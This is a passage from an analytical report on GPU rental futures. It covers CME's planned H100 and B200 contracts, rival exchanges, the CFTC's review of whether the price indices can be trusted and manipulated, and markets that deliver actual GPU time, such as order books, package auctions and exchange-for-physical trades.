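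The H100 comes in several versions. The PCIe version plugs into an ordinary server, while the SXM version sits on a special board with faster links between the GPUs. RunPod charges $2.89 an hour for the PCIe version and $4.39 for the SXM version.

#### Networking

Training a large model requires thousands of GPUs to exchange results constantly, so the servers need a very fast network such as InfiniBand, which a chatbot running on one server can do without. CoreWeave's $6.16 price is for GPUs in an eight-GPU server with InfiniBand, while Koyeb rents out eight H100s for $2.50 each. The extra charge for networking will rise and fall with the demand for training, so a laboratory that rents networked clusters could pay more even as ordinary H100s get cheaper.

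#### Region

Silicon Data's chief executive, Carmen Li, said in CME Group's May announcement that prices "vary dramatically across providers, regions and contract structures". A developer that must keep its users' data in Germany, for example, could buy futures and lose money on them if new American data centres bring the index down. If German capacity stayed scarce, its GPUs would get no cheaper.

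#### Length of contract

This is probably the most serious gap, because most of the money in GPU rental goes into longer contracts, while CME's indices track on-demand rents. Contract and on-demand rents moved in opposite directions over the winter of 2025–26, and SemiAnalysis found some customers renewing H100 contracts at the same rate they had agreed to two or three years earlier.

If a developer has already fixed its rent in this way, buying futures adds to its risk. Suppose it pays a fixed $2.40 an hour and buys 1,000 contracts at $2.40, and the index settles at $2.00. It loses $292,000 on the futures and its rent stays the same, so its GPUs effectively cost $2.80 an hour. Such a developer needs futures only for the period after its rental contract ends.

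#### Bundled services

CME's indices leave out hyperscalers, which often sell GPUs as part of a discounted bundle. Hyperscaler customers who used the futures would therefore be hedging against neocloud prices, which can move quite differently from the prices they pay. When neoclouds badly need customers and cut their rents, a hyperscaler may keep its list price the same and privately offer a few large clients a better deal.

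#### Performance

Two rentals can match on all these points and still do different amounts of work. The 38% difference that Silicon Data found between rented Nvidia GPUs is an extreme. *AI Benchmark Democratization and Carpentry* (2025) cites an earlier study of five large clusters that found an average variation of 8% and a maximum of 22%, with a few outliers that took up to 1.5 times as long as the median GPU.

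Performance varies partly because each chip adjusts its own speed to stay within its power limit, and some chips have to slow down more than others. The most compute-intensive programs vary the most. The variation is also larger for jobs that use many GPUs, since the fast ones often have to wait for the slow ones. The network can matter even more than the chips. *Unmasking Performance Variability in GPU Codes on Supercomputers* (2025) found that network performance was the main reason running times varied in repeated tests of scientific and AI programs on two American supercomputers, Perlmutter and Frontier.

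Futures fix the price of an hour but not how much work the GPU does in it. If a developer has hedged 730,000 hours and its machines turn out to be 8% slower than it assumed, it needs about 63,500 more hours at the going rent. A developer that keeps the same machines for a year can measure them and plan for this, because a GPU's performance changes little over time, but one that rents by the hour may get different machines each time.

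### Rival contracts

Three other exchanges plan to compete with CME. They differ mainly in the prices they settle on.

| Plan | Settles on | How | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|
| CME with Silicon Data | On-demand rents at neoclouds for the H100 and the B200 | Cash | Not yet launched in mid-November |
| ICE with Ornn | Ornn's Compute Price Index | Against the published index | Announced in May, no launch date by late September |
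| Nodal with Compute Desk | Compute Desk's rental index for Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell generations | Cash, guaranteed by Nodal's own clearing house | Announced on 3 September, seeking approval in mid-November |
| Architect with Ornn | The cost of compute on GPUs from several makers | Futures and options on Architect's own exchange | Seeking approval in mid-November |

Intercontinental Exchange (ICE) is CME's only rival of similar size. *엔비디아 GPU도 원유처럼 선물거래⋯美 당국, 출시 연기* (정, 2026) reported in September that ICE had announced its GPU futures but no start date. ICE also plans futures with NATIVX, a compute exchange whose COIL index adjusts the price of compute for energy use and includes the cost of connectivity. ICE wants these to trade alongside its natural gas and electricity contracts, which would let a data-centre operator hedge its income and its power bill in the same place.

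Architect is much smaller, but it has bought IMX Health, which already has a CFTC licence to run a futures exchange. Architect plans to cover several chip makers, which could help companies that rent AMD's GPUs, since neither of CME's contracts tracks them. Nodal plans to cover the whole Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, so its plan may suit H200 renters better than CME's.

Traders can already bet on GPU prices at Kalshi. Kutler reports that companies can use Kalshi's markets to lock in a price, although the forward curves based on those markets are not for sale. Companies can also arrange larger trades privately and have Kalshi execute them.

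Four exchanges with three main price sources may be too many for a new market. Hedgers generally prefer the busiest contract because they can trade it cheaply, and if early trading splits four ways, none might become busy. The contracts are also poor substitutes for one another. A neocloud that sells CME futures and later buys ICE futures to offset them would still gain or lose whenever Silicon Data's index and Ornn's moved apart.

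The rival indices from Silicon Data and Ornn both follow short-term rents at smaller clouds, although the largest customers pay contract rates. SemiAnalysis has started an index of one-year H100 rents, which would be closer to what those customers pay. But it relies on a monthly survey of private deals, and an exchange would struggle to settle futures every month against prices that so few people can check.

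## The US regulator's review: can the reference prices be trusted?

Because the first compute futures will probably settle in cash, an error in the published rental price would send money to the wrong side of the contract. Traders could not correct the error by delivering GPU time, as WTI traders can by delivering barrels of oil.

US law gives exchanges the first responsibility for ensuring that reference prices can be trusted. The Commodity Exchange Act sets 23 "core principles" for the exchanges that the CFTC regulates. Core Principle 3 allows an exchange to list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation", and Core Principle 4 requires the exchange to monitor trading for manipulation and prevent it.

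Under the CFTC's guidance, the settlement price of a cash-settled contract must be reliable, publicly available, timely and acceptable to the companies that trade the good. The cash market, where people buy and sell the good itself, must also be liquid and hard to manipulate.

To list a new contract, an exchange can either certify that the contract complies with the law and start trading almost at once, or ask the CFTC for approval and wait. When CME certified crude oil futures that would trade around the clock, the CFTC suspended them. The CFTC's chairman, Michael Selig, called CME's decision "wholly inappropriate" and encouraged exchanges to talk to his staff before listing novel contracts, Markets Media reports. For compute, CME asked the CFTC for approval.

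### The request for comment

The CFTC requested public comment on compute derivatives on 19 August 2026, with a deadline of 20 October. Selig cast the only recorded vote. PYMNTS's *CFTC Prepares to Draft Rules for Trading Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026) treats the request as a step towards new rules. Finance Magnates noted that the request was separate from the review of CME's contracts and did not itself delay them.

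The CFTC sees value in a public price for compute, but its preliminary view is that compute may still lack fungibility, standardisation and sufficient liquidity. A good is fungible if buyers don't care which unit they get. To make compute fungible, an exchange would have to standardise details such as region and contract terms in both the index and anything it delivers.

The second worry is private deals, which account for most of the money. The Commission asks whether contracts should settle on data that it "may not be able to observe, verify, or surveil". It also warns that dominant companies may have enough pricing power to manipulate the market or give some customers better terms. The companies best able to move a reference price may also be the ones that supply the GPUs and report the prices.

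| The CFTC's question | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| How much compute do companies trade in each type of rental, and how many of them trade it? | A price from a handful of deals is easy to distort |
| Does any existing price series pass the test for cash settlement, and what should the CFTC do if none does? | Without one, a cash-settled contract cannot meet Core Principle 3 |
| What would stop a cloud company from changing a posted rate, moving capacity to or from a venue, or timing its deals to shift an index? | Each method could pay off for a company that holds futures |
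| Should exchanges have to share information with every cloud company and venue behind an index? | An exchange cannot investigate rentals that it cannot see |
| How should exchanges estimate the supply available for delivery? | The estimate helps set the largest position that one trader may hold |
| Would futures change how cloud companies post prices, structure private deals or allocate GPUs? | Renters could feel the effects even if they never trade |
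| Do retail traders need special protection when the good is geopolitically sensitive? | A new export rule, for example, could move prices overnight |

An index's past accuracy is only partial evidence that it will stay accurate. It may have a good record because nobody has yet had a reason to distort it, and cloud companies may set their posted prices differently once millions of dollars depend on them.

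### How each company builds its index

#### Silicon Data

When Silicon Data launched its daily H100 index in May 2025, it said it used 3.5 million price points from rental platforms worldwide and standardised them across H100 configurations (Silicon Data, 2025).

Such an adjustment has to estimate what each extra feature is worth. Suppose a plain H100 rents for $2.80 and one with a fast network for $3.20. If the network usually adds 40 cents, the index can subtract that and count both as $2.80. But if customers start paying 60 cents for the network, the second GPU rents for $3.40, and an index that still subtracts 40 cents counts it as $3.00. The index rises although the price of a plain H100 has not changed.

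Descriptions of Silicon Data's coverage differ. 金融界's *两款算力期货，10月5日挂牌* (2026) lists cloud companies, hyperscalers, data centres that rent out space, and private rentals among the company's sources. CME says the indices behind its futures use on-demand neocloud prices and exclude hyperscalers. Silicon Data may collect prices widely and then filter them for these indices.

Outsiders cannot reproduce the calculation. According to the blog of AI CERTs, which sells AI training courses and is a weak source on this point, Silicon Data gives non-subscribers only general weighting rules and keeps its list of providers private. The blog also reports that Silicon Data revised past index values in December 2025. Corrections are normal in statistics, but they cause problems for futures because the losing side has already paid based on the old values.

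#### Ornn

Ornn calculates its Compute Price Index, which ICE and Architect plan to use, from transactions. It described the index to Markets Media as "settlement-grade". A completed rental is better evidence of the market price than an advertised price, which nobody may be paying. But Ornn mostly sees short-term deals at smaller clouds, so its index can jump when a few customers urgently need GPUs.

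*SDH100RT SDB200RT Silicon Index*, an unofficial guide to Silicon Data's indices, describes such a case in May 2026. Ornn's H100 price jumped to about $3.20 and fell back, while Silicon Data's rose steadily. Both ended near $2.63, but at Ornn's peak they differed by at least 57 cents, or $416 on a contract of 730 GPU-hours. Semafor reported that month that H100 rents had risen 63%. It used Ornn's data, so the figure may reflect the same spike.

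Ornn's index may have reflected a real squeeze that slower prices missed, or it may have given too much weight to a few unusual deals. An outsider would need data on the underlying rentals to tell which index was right.

#### Compute Desk

Compute Desk collects invoices for fixed-term rentals, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Compute Desk Wants to Give GPU Hours a Price Tape* (2026). It publishes separate indices for the H100, H200, B200 and B300 through Bloomberg and another data service, General Index. Nodal, which plans to settle futures on Compute Desk's daily blended prices, told Markets Media that these prices have "exclusive coverage of private compute transactions".

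This approach comes closest to the contracts that account for most of the money. Compute Desk still depends on companies to share their invoices. It names Meta as an early user or partner, but it may not see every large contract Meta signs.

An index of invoices also has to separate new deals from old ones. Suppose half the customers agreed to pay $2.00 an hour last year and the other half agreed to pay $3.00 this week. The average invoice is $2.50, but nobody can rent a GPU at that price today. An index of only new contracts measures the current market better, but on some days there may be very few new contracts.

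#### Other methods

SemiAnalysis publishes more of its method than most index publishers. Its composite index takes at most one price per provider each hour, so a provider cannot gain influence by posting the same offer many times. It favours sources whose prices change over those whose list prices stay fixed for months.

It also guards against jumps caused by a change in the sample. If three providers charge $2.00, $3.00 and $4.00, their average is $3.00. If the most expensive one drops out for an hour, the average falls to $2.50 although nobody has cut a price. An index can avoid this by comparing each provider's price only with its own earlier price.

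CF Benchmarks has designed an index that uses on-demand prices for the H100 SXM, collected automatically from the systems of approved providers and marketplaces. The company wants others to be able to reproduce the calculation, and it mentions perpetual futures as a possible use. However, these prices are offers that customers may not have accepted.

| Index | Where the prices come from | Advantage | Main weakness |
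|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon Data (for CME) | Rental platforms and other sources, with adjustments for configuration | Broad sample and the longest daily record of the three futures indices | Outsiders cannot check the weights or the providers |
| Ornn (for ICE and Architect) | Completed rentals, mostly short-term | Someone actually paid the price | Little view of large private contracts |
| Compute Desk (for Nodal) | Invoices for fixed-term contracts | Closer to how large customers buy | Depends on private documents |
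| SemiAnalysis composite | Many types of cloud company, plus surveys | One price per provider each hour | Includes some judgement about sources |
| CF Benchmarks | Automated on-demand price lists | Others can reproduce it | Uses offers, not payments |

Anyone can check a posted price, but many customers pay a different amount. Private invoices show what customers pay, but the public has to trust the company that collects them.

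### How one cloud company could move a thin index

Suppose five neoclouds post H100 prices of $2.60, $2.80, $3.00, $3.20 and $3.40, and an index is their simple average, $3.00. The most expensive neocloud has sold 5,000 futures contracts, each for 730 GPU-hours, so it gains when the index falls. It rents out 200 GPUs on demand, and its other customers have fixed-price contracts.

The neocloud cuts its posted price to $2.40 for the whole month. The average drops to $2.80, and the neocloud gains 20 cents on each of 3.65 million GPU-hours, or $730,000. It loses $1.00 an hour on each of 200 GPUs, or $146,000 over the month. Its net gain is $584,000, although the market has barely changed. If it lists the new price on its website but marks the GPUs "sold out", the trick might cost it nothing.

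In general, let *w* be the company's weight in the index, *H* the number of GPU-hours in its futures position and *G* the number it actually sells at the posted price. If it lowers the price by *d*, it gains *w* × *d* × *H* on the futures and loses *d* × *G* in rent. The manipulation pays if

*w* × *H* > *G*.

Whether the company profits does not depend on the size of the price cut. With 50 equally weighted providers instead of five, the same company would gain only $73,000 and lose $146,000, so it would have no incentive to cut its price. It would need more than 10,000 contracts to make a profit.

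The condition for profitable manipulation changes if the index uses transactions weighted by volume. If the index covers *V* GPU-hours in total, the company's weight is *G* ÷ *V*. Selling cheaply is then profitable when *H* > *V*, meaning the company's futures position is larger than the entire volume in the index. An index based on a small sample is therefore vulnerable to manipulation when the futures market is large, even if every recorded deal is real.

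The deals may also exist only on paper. Two companies with the same owner could rent GPUs to each other at $2.00 an hour, and the owner would keep the money. The CFTC's question about venues raises a less obvious possibility, that a cloud company could offer its cheapest GPUs on a marketplace that feeds the index and rent the rest privately at a higher price.

Shortages make all this easier. SemiAnalysis found on-demand H100s sold out in March and April 2026. During a shortage, an index of completed deals has few deals to draw on, and posted prices may be for GPUs that nobody can rent.

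### How a posted GPU price can hide a storage discount

A price can mislead even if no one manipulates it. Suppose a developer rents 100 H100s for a month at the posted price of $3.00 per GPU-hour, which costs $219,000. Storing 500,000 gigabytes of data at 7 cents per gigabyte adds $35,000, bringing the full bill to $254,000.

When demand weakens, the neocloud offers the storage free and keeps the GPU price the same. The developer now pays $219,000 in total. If the storage is still worth $35,000, the GPUs have cost the developer only $184,000, or $2.52 an hour, but the index still records $3.00.

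If the neocloud had hedged by selling 100 futures at $3.00, it would receive nothing from them even though its income had fallen by $35,000, because the discount is on a different line of the bill from the GPU price. A competitor that cut its GPU price openly would lower the index, so the index would partly depend on how companies present their discounts.

The publisher of an invoice-based index can detect this only if it sees the whole bill and knows the normal price of storage. Large customers often negotiate every item at once, so there may be no normal price. Free engineering help, credits for future use or a later start date can hide a discount in the same way.

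### Safeguards and what they leave open

The simplest protection is to settle futures on an average over the month, as electricity futures often do. Someone who distorts the price for one day in 30 then moves the settlement by only a thirtieth as much. Averaging does little against a cloud company that keeps a false price on its website all month.

Limits on each provider's influence also help. A median, the middle price, is less sensitive to extreme values than an average. In the example with five neoclouds, the cut from $3.40 to $2.40 still lowers both the median and the average from $3.00 to $2.80. But a further cut to $1.40 by the same company would lower the average to $2.60 and leave the median at $2.80.

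The CFTC asks what minimum volume, frequency and number of contributors would be appropriate for compute. Strict thresholds would make manipulation harder but might rule out the indices that exist now. An exchange would also need a plan for when an index falls below a threshold, because traders would already hold contracts that settle on that index.

Position limits directly limit the profit from manipulating the index. The CFTC usually caps a speculator's position in the last month of a contract at a quarter of the deliverable supply. If the index covered 1,000 GPUs rented throughout the month and an exchange applied the same fraction to them, one trader could hold 250 contracts. The neocloud in the example would then gain $36,500 from its price cut and lose $146,000.

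The same limit might make the market too small to be useful. At $3.00 an hour, 250 contracts are worth about $550,000, which is trivial for a large AI laboratory. Companies that hedge can seek exemptions, but the neocloud with a reason to distort the index could also be hedging. It could also hold positions on several exchanges or in private contracts, so no single exchange would see the total.

Information-sharing agreements would address part of this. If CME could ask a neocloud for its rental records, it could check whether customers had actually rented at a posted price. The CFTC asks whether exchanges should have to sign such an agreement with every provider and venue in an index, and whether that is legally and technically feasible. A provider that does not trade futures has little reason to sign. If it refuses, the publisher might have to drop it from the index and accept a smaller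 sample.

Two decades ago, the CFTC charged Dynegy with reporting false natural gas trades, so false reports about GPU rentals could also be risky. A company that lowers its own posted price is harder to prosecute because it can say it wanted more customers.

Silicon Data's independence is also a concern. *Nvidia GPU rentals become a tradable commodity on 5 October* (Dina, 2026) reports that CME and the trading firms DRW, Jump and Wintermute all own stakes in the company. An exchange earns fees when people trade, and trading firms can profit from knowing how an index behaves. These stakes do not show that anyone has interfered with the index, but they make CME's choice of Silicon Data weaker evidence of the index's quality than the same choice by a disinterested exchange.

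The alternatives have interests too. Compute Desk says it does not trade for its own account, according to Nexithon Technologies, but it runs a venue where buyers and sellers negotiate rentals, so it benefits if the market grows. SemiAnalysis acknowledges that it arranges some of the rentals it uses to check its survey. The CFTC could require publishers to separate the people who calculate prices from those who sell trading services, and let an outside auditor inspect the data.

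The new GPU assessments from Platts partly answer the CFTC's question about whether compute has a price reporting agency, but they do not cover the large private contracts.

### What the comment letters asked for

Ornn, in one of the more than 100 responses, asked the CFTC to use existing law. *Ornn AI calls for existing CFTC framework to regulate compute derivatives* (Lai, 2026) reports that the company wants a "principles-based" approach that keeps the current protections against manipulation and distorted settlement prices. Each contract would have to meet general standards, with no special rulebook for compute.

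Ornn would benefit from a quick answer because two exchanges plan to use its index, but its argument has some merit. The existing test already covers whether the price is reliable and the market liquid, and the CFTC could apply it to compute without years of rule-making. But general principles don't specify how many rentals are enough, so the CFTC would have to settle such numbers privately with each exchange or publish them.

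The Hyperliquid Policy Center filed its letter on 20 October, the last day for comments. It wants the CFTC to allow compute futures on regulated American exchanges. EconoTimes' *Hyperliquid Policy Center Urges CFTC to Permit AI Compute Futures* (2026) reports that the group proposed contracts on both GPU rents and the price of AI tokens. For perpetual futures, the group favours the CFTC's existing case-by-case reviews, along with standards for settlement prices, surveillance and risk controls, according to Srinivasan.

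The two groups agree more than they disagree, and both have an interest in the market opening. The sceptics emphasise other problems. Ty Greenberg objects that nobody has to report compute deals, which bears directly on the CFTC's question about data it cannot verify. Nexithon Technologies points out that the planned futures depend on liquidity that does not yet exist, and thinks that checking and clearing actual GPU capacity will be harder than publishing a price.

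AI CERTs expects regulators to want a significant data history before they approve a listing. The B200 contract is the weaker of CME's two by this measure, because its index was about eight months old when CME published the terms, compared with 15 months for the H100 index.

If the CFTC waits for a transparent cash market before it allows futures, as sceptics want, companies may never have much reason to make that market transparent. Futures could encourage them to report prices, as oil futures encouraged trade in crude. But a bad first contract would leave hedgers with losses and could put them off futures for years.

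### Duffy's complaint about Kalshi

CME's chairman, Terry Duffy, objected in August that his company faced a long review while Kalshi already offered a similar product. Bautzer (2026) reported the complaint in *CFTC accused of 'double standards' on compute futures*, two days after the CFTC issued its request for comment.

Kalshi is a CFTC-regulated exchange that runs prediction markets, where a contract usually pays $1 if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise. For example, a contract might pay out if the H100 index ends the month at $3.00 or more. Someone who needs protection against higher rents can buy many of these contracts, but they pay the same amount whether the index ends at $3.00 or $4.00.

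Duffy has a point about manipulation, because both products depend on a published price. A small distortion can be more profitable with prediction-market contracts than with futures. Suppose the index is at $2.99 on the last day and a trader holds 100,000 contracts that each pay $1 if it reaches $3.00. Pushing the index up by one cent earns the trader $100,000. To make as much from one cent on CME's futures, the trader would need about 13,700 contracts.

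There are still reasons to treat the products differently. A prediction-market buyer can lose only the price of the contract, while a futures trader may have to post more margin as losses grow. CME's contracts are also designed for large commercial hedges and could attract far more money, which would increase the reward for manipulating the index. These differences justify closer attention to CME, but they do not explain why it should be doubtful for CME to use a GPU price that is good enough for another exchange.

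### Perpetual futures

The CFTC's treatment of perpetual futures has also frustrated CME. In May 2026 Kalshi and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase said they had approval to launch perpetual futures on cryptocurrencies, the first on regulated American exchanges. CME complained that the CFTC had rushed through a novel and complex product without its traditional full review, according to Traders Union's *CME Group to sue CFTC over perpetual futures approval*. In September the CFTC used nearly the same words to justify taking longer to review CME's compute futures.

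CME sued the CFTC in June. Law360's *CME Group Sues CFTC Over Perpetual Contracts Approval* reports CME's argument that the agency "overrode Congress's definition of the term 'swap'" when it approved Kalshi's bitcoin contracts. Swaps are contracts to exchange payments over time, and they fall under different rules from futures. If the court agrees with CME, perpetual futures on compute could face the same legal obstacle.

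The CFTC has continued to open the market. In November it approved the first blockchain-based derivatives exchanges, for Backpack and tZERO (Halvorsen, 2026, *CFTC clears blockchain derivatives exchanges in blitz*). It acted through staff action, so a later CFTC could change course more easily than if Congress had passed a law.

Perpetual futures on GPU rents already exist outside CFTC-regulated exchanges. Helix's *NVIDIA H100 Hourly Perp (H100)* describes one on Injective, a blockchain built for financial trading. The contract's index updates once an hour. Helix suggests that AI laboratories and data centres could use the contract to fix their costs and that trading firms could use it to hedge AI shares.

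A perpetual relies on its index more than an ordinary future does, because the regular payments between buyers and sellers depend on it throughout the contract's life. An exchange may also use the index to decide when a trader has run out of collateral.

Suppose a trader buys at $3.00 per GPU-hour and puts up 30 cents. A faulty reading lowers the index to $2.70 for one hour. The exchange closes the position and the trader loses the 30 cents, even if the index then returns to $3.00. The same error would move the monthly average of an hourly index by less than a twentieth of a cent.

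For this reason, a perpetual probably needs a better index than a monthly future, along with safeguards that ignore sudden, isolated changes, although these may also delay recognition of a real spike. The CFTC asks what extra protection traders would need. The best commercial argument for perpetuals is their flexible timing, which suits a developer that does not know when it will need GPUs. For most companies with a monthly bill, an ordinary monthly future is easier to budget for.

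### CME's filing since September

Under CFTC rules, a request for approval starts a 45-day review, which the agency can extend by another 45 days. The CFTC gave notice of an extension for CME's contracts on 21 September, two weeks before their planned launch. The extended review ends on 9 November, which is consistent with a filing on 11 August, the day CME published its terms.

Silicon Data's chief executive, Carmen Li, called the extra scrutiny normal for a new derivatives market and said a later launch would not change the case for it, according to 金融界. In late October, Duffy was still waiting for approval and hoped it would come "sooner rather than later" (Basar, 2026, *CME on Track for Record Year*).

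Under the same rules, a contract normally counts as approved when the review period ends, unless the CFTC has told the exchange otherwise or the exchange has agreed to more time. CME can also restart the review period by making a substantial change to the contract's terms. No approval or refusal appears to have become public by early December.

CME most likely agreed to more time or changed its filing. It would have good reason to announce an approval, and a formal refusal would probably have made news. Alternatively, CME may have permission and be waiting for trading firms and brokers to prepare.

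Its smaller competitors were no further along in late November, when Nexithon Technologies described Nodal, Architect and Liquid Compute, a third partner of Compute Desk, as still in a regulatory process. As of early December 2026, companies can hedge GPU rents on a regulated American exchange through Kalshi's prediction markets, but the futures that CME and its rivals have designed do not appear to be trading.

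## Markets that deliver actual GPU time

A cash-settled future pays a laboratory when rents rise, but it does not supply GPUs or take back machines that the laboratory has reserved and no longer needs. Jasper Zhang, head of the compute marketplace Hyperbolic, raises the second problem in EconoTimes' *Hyperbolic CEO Proposes Market for Reselling Unused GPU Capacity* (2026). Even in a shortage, AI start-ups are quietly trying to pass on servers they have committed to, according to brokers cited in The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*. Marketplaces for GPU time itself would help with both problems.

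### The order book at SF Compute

San Francisco Compute (SF Compute) says it began as an AI laboratory that took on too large a cluster and had to sublet it or go out of business. It now runs clusters, many of them for outside investors, and a market where customers can buy GPU time and sell it back. Contracts range from one server for an hour to thousands of servers for several years.

Buyers and sellers send their offers to an order book, a running list of everything on offer. SF Compute's *Orders* asks a buyer to specify:

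- the exact type of machine, which can include its region and data centre
- the number of nodes, each a server with eight GPUs
- the start and end times
- the highest price the buyer will pay per node-hour

On SF Compute, a buyer might offer up to $18 per node-hour, or $2.25 per GPU-hour, for one node over 12 hours. If a seller is already asking $15, the buyer pays $15, because the earlier order sets the price. If nobody will sell for $18 or less, SF Compute cancels the order unless the buyer has chosen to leave it open. A buy order normally fills completely or not at all, since four servers are little use to a job that needs 16. Sellers usually accept partial sales, down to one node for one minute.

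#### Reselling a block of hours

A customer can sell any part of its time, including the middle. In an example from SF Compute, a customer owns a node for 12 hours, keeps the first two and the last four, and sells the six in between. At $8 per node-hour, it receives $48 before fees. It has to save its work and shut down before the gap, then start again on a new machine. If this interruption costs $32, and the customer wants a 10% margin and pays a 10% fee, the sale is worthwhile only above $6.52 per node-hour.

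Customers can also agree in advance to give up their reserved time for a set price. For example, a customer reserves a node at up to $20 per node-hour, and SF Compute offers the same hours to everyone else at $25. If someone buys them, the customer's machine stops with at most a minute's warning, and the customer collects the $25 minus a fee. This resembles interruptible rental, except that the customer profits from the interruption.

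SF Compute reported in September 2026 that customers recovered an average of 25% of their spending through resale. A customer that bought at $4.50 per GPU-hour would therefore have paid a net $3.375 per hour bought. If it sold 30% of its hours to recover that money, each hour it kept cost $4.82, compared with $6.43 if the 30% had gone unused. Resale therefore mainly reduces waste, and it would probably recover less in a glut, when other customers also have idle GPU time to sell.

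#### When a machine fails

SF Compute's *Instance types* tells customers to expect their clusters to break. McNulty (2026), in *Nobody knows what a used GPU cluster is worth*, puts the failure rate of modern data-centre GPUs at roughly 9% a year. At that rate, about one GPU will fail during a month-long job on 128 GPUs.

When a node fails, SF Compute first tries to replace it with a working one. If it can't, it refunds the customer, who can buy another node at the current price. Suppose a node fails with ten days left on a rental at $24 per node-hour. The refund for those days is $5,760. If the price has risen to $32, a replacement costs $7,680, and the customer has to pay the other $1,920. The new node also has to be on the same network as the rest of the cluster to join the job.

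Under SF Compute's *Terms of Service* (2025), customers must claim a refund for downtime within seven days of the end of the month. The company has 60 days from the end of that month to decide, so a customer may have to pay for replacement GPU time long before getting any refund.

#### Size and prices

SF Compute is small. Around the time of its $40 million funding round, it managed several thousand GPUs worth more than $100 million and took roughly 10% of each transaction, according to eWeek's *SF Compute Raises $40M to Build Marketplace for AI Compute Capacity*. Several thousand GPUs is about 0.1% of the number the neoclouds' 8 gigawatts would power.

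Since May 2026, customers' software has been able to read the whole order book, without the traders' names. But the prices in the company's guides are examples, and its terms forbid customers to republish market data without permission, so an outsider would struggle to build an index from these trades. SF Compute's *How the market works*, an early guide, warned that there was no single price per GPU-hour, because 128 H100s for a month might cost less per hour than 16 for an hour.

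SF Compute also trades on its own market. Its research product, givemeanode, buys the GPU time it needs and sells any it doesn't need. This gives other customers someone to trade with, but it would be a concern if futures ever settled on the market's prices.

Hyperbolic offers idle machines from about 30 neoclouds through one interface. Nexithon Technologies' *Hyperbolic's $30M Bet That GPU Capacity Becomes a Traded Market* (2026) reports Zhang's figure of roughly $200 million of capacity a year. At $3 per GPU-hour, that is about 7,600 GPUs running all year.

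### Package auctions

OneChronos, which builds electronic exchanges, plans to auction GPU time with Auctionomics, a firm co-founded by the Stanford economist Paul Milgrom. Milgrom won a Nobel Prize in 2020 for his work on auctions and is best known for the design of radio spectrum auctions. The GPU auctions would let bidders name a price for an entire package of GPU time.

A training run needs its GPUs as a package because they have to share one fast network, which in practice usually means one site, and the laboratory needs all of them at once for days or weeks. The laboratory can save a run's progress, but it can resume the run later only if it finds another suitable cluster.

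#### Two weeks on 128 GPUs

In this invented example, a neocloud has 128 linked GPUs free for two weeks. A laboratory's training run needs both weeks. A start-up wants only the first week, and a film studio only the second. The studio would pay either $50,000 or $120,000, depending on a deadline that the others don't know about.

| Most that each would pay | Week 1 only | Week 2 only | Both weeks |
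|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | $0 | $0 | $140,000 |
| Start-up | $60,000 | – | – |
| Film studio | – | $50,000 or $120,000 | – |

First, the neocloud auctions the weeks one after the other, raising the price in each auction until one bidder is left. The laboratory has to pay about $60,000 to win week 1. If the studio then drops out of the bidding for week 2 at $50,000, the laboratory gets both weeks for $110,000 and comes out $30,000 ahead.

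If the studio keeps bidding up to $120,000, the laboratory will still outbid it, because week 1 is worthless without week 2. The laboratory then pays $180,000 for a run worth $140,000 and loses $40,000. If the two cases are equally likely, the laboratory would lose $5,000 on average by taking part, so it does not bid. When the studio has no urgent deadline, the GPUs therefore go to jobs worth $110,000 instead of a training run worth $140,000.

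In a package auction, everyone bids at once, and the auctioneer accepts the combination of bids with the highest total. The laboratory can offer $140,000 for both weeks or nothing, so it never ends up with only half of what it needs. If the studio bids $50,000, the laboratory wins because the two smaller bids total only $110,000. If the studio bids $120,000, the smaller bids total $180,000, and the laboratory loses but pays nothing.

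SF Compute's all-or-nothing orders give the same protection against buying half a package. But an order book matches orders as they arrive, so if the start-up buys week 1 on Monday, the laboratory's order for both weeks can no longer fill, even if nobody else wants week 2.

#### Substitutes, prices and the launch

A package auction can also account for substitutes. As Salmon explains, a bidder might prefer B200s but accept more hours on H100s at a slightly lower price. OneChronos expects AI agents to turn plain-English requests into detailed bids. Bidders need this help because they could never list every combination themselves. Sixteen servers over seven days make 112 server-days, which a buyer could combine in about 5 × 10³³ ways.

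In a package auction, smaller bidders must together outbid the package bidder, and each may bid low in the hope that the others will pay more. If the start-up offers only $30,000 and the studio $100,000, the laboratory wins with $140,000, although the other two together valued the weeks at $180,000. The auction also gives no separate price for week 1, so an index publisher would have to estimate one.

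Buyers tend to think in tokens and sellers in clusters, and Auctionomics spent much of its time deciding what to sell. Upstarts Media's *The Startup And Nobel Prize Winner Building The First GPU Auction Market* reports that it settled on a "building block" that Milgrom won't describe in detail, so outsiders can't judge how well it handles differences between clusters. Salmon wrote in September 2025 that the launch seemed imminent, but it is unclear whether trading has begun.

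Simpler auctions already exist. Computable's *Buy GPU hours for the exact weeks you need* (2026) invited sealed bids by 31 July for H100 servers between August and January. Each bidder named a number of servers, the weeks and a price, and winners pay what they bid. Fluence, another marketplace, opened auctions in August for clusters with fixed dates, with more than 6,000 GPUs in 13 countries, according to a company statement in Fortune (2026).

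### Exchange-for-physical trades

On 8 July 2026, Architect Financial Technologies (2026) announced a partnership with Compute Desk to launch an exchange-for-physical market for GPU compute. In this kind of trade, long familiar in oil markets, two companies with opposite futures positions agree on an actual GPU rental. They close their futures against each other and set the rental rate at the futures price plus or minus an agreed difference.

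Suppose a laboratory bought futures at $3.00 per GPU-hour and a neocloud sold futures at $3.20, each trading with somebody else. The futures price is now $3.60. The laboratory wants H100s in Frankfurt with a fast network, which it and the neocloud agree are worth 25 cents more than the futures price.

| Dollars per GPU-hour | Laboratory | Neocloud |
|---|---|---|
| Original futures price | Bought at 3.00 | Sold at 3.20 |
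| Result of closing at 3.60 | Gains 0.60 | Loses 0.40 |
| Rental at 3.60 + 0.25 | Pays 3.85 | Receives 3.85 |
| Overall price | 3.25 | 3.45 |

Each company ends up with its original futures price plus 25 cents, whatever the futures price is on the day of the exchange. For 100 GPUs over a 730-hour month, the laboratory's total cost is $237,250.

With cash settlement, the laboratory would not know the gap between its rent and the index until the month was over. Here it gets the GPUs and knows the gap as soon as it signs. It still carries the risk of a wider gap until it signs. If Frankfurt runs short of GPUs before then, the neocloud may ask for 80 cents more instead of 25.

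The two companies can agree on any machine, so the exchange does not have to define a standard one. But it must check that the rental is real, or traders could use the procedure to disguise private futures trades. The larger drawback is that nobody has to take part, so a neocloud with no spare GPUs can refuse.

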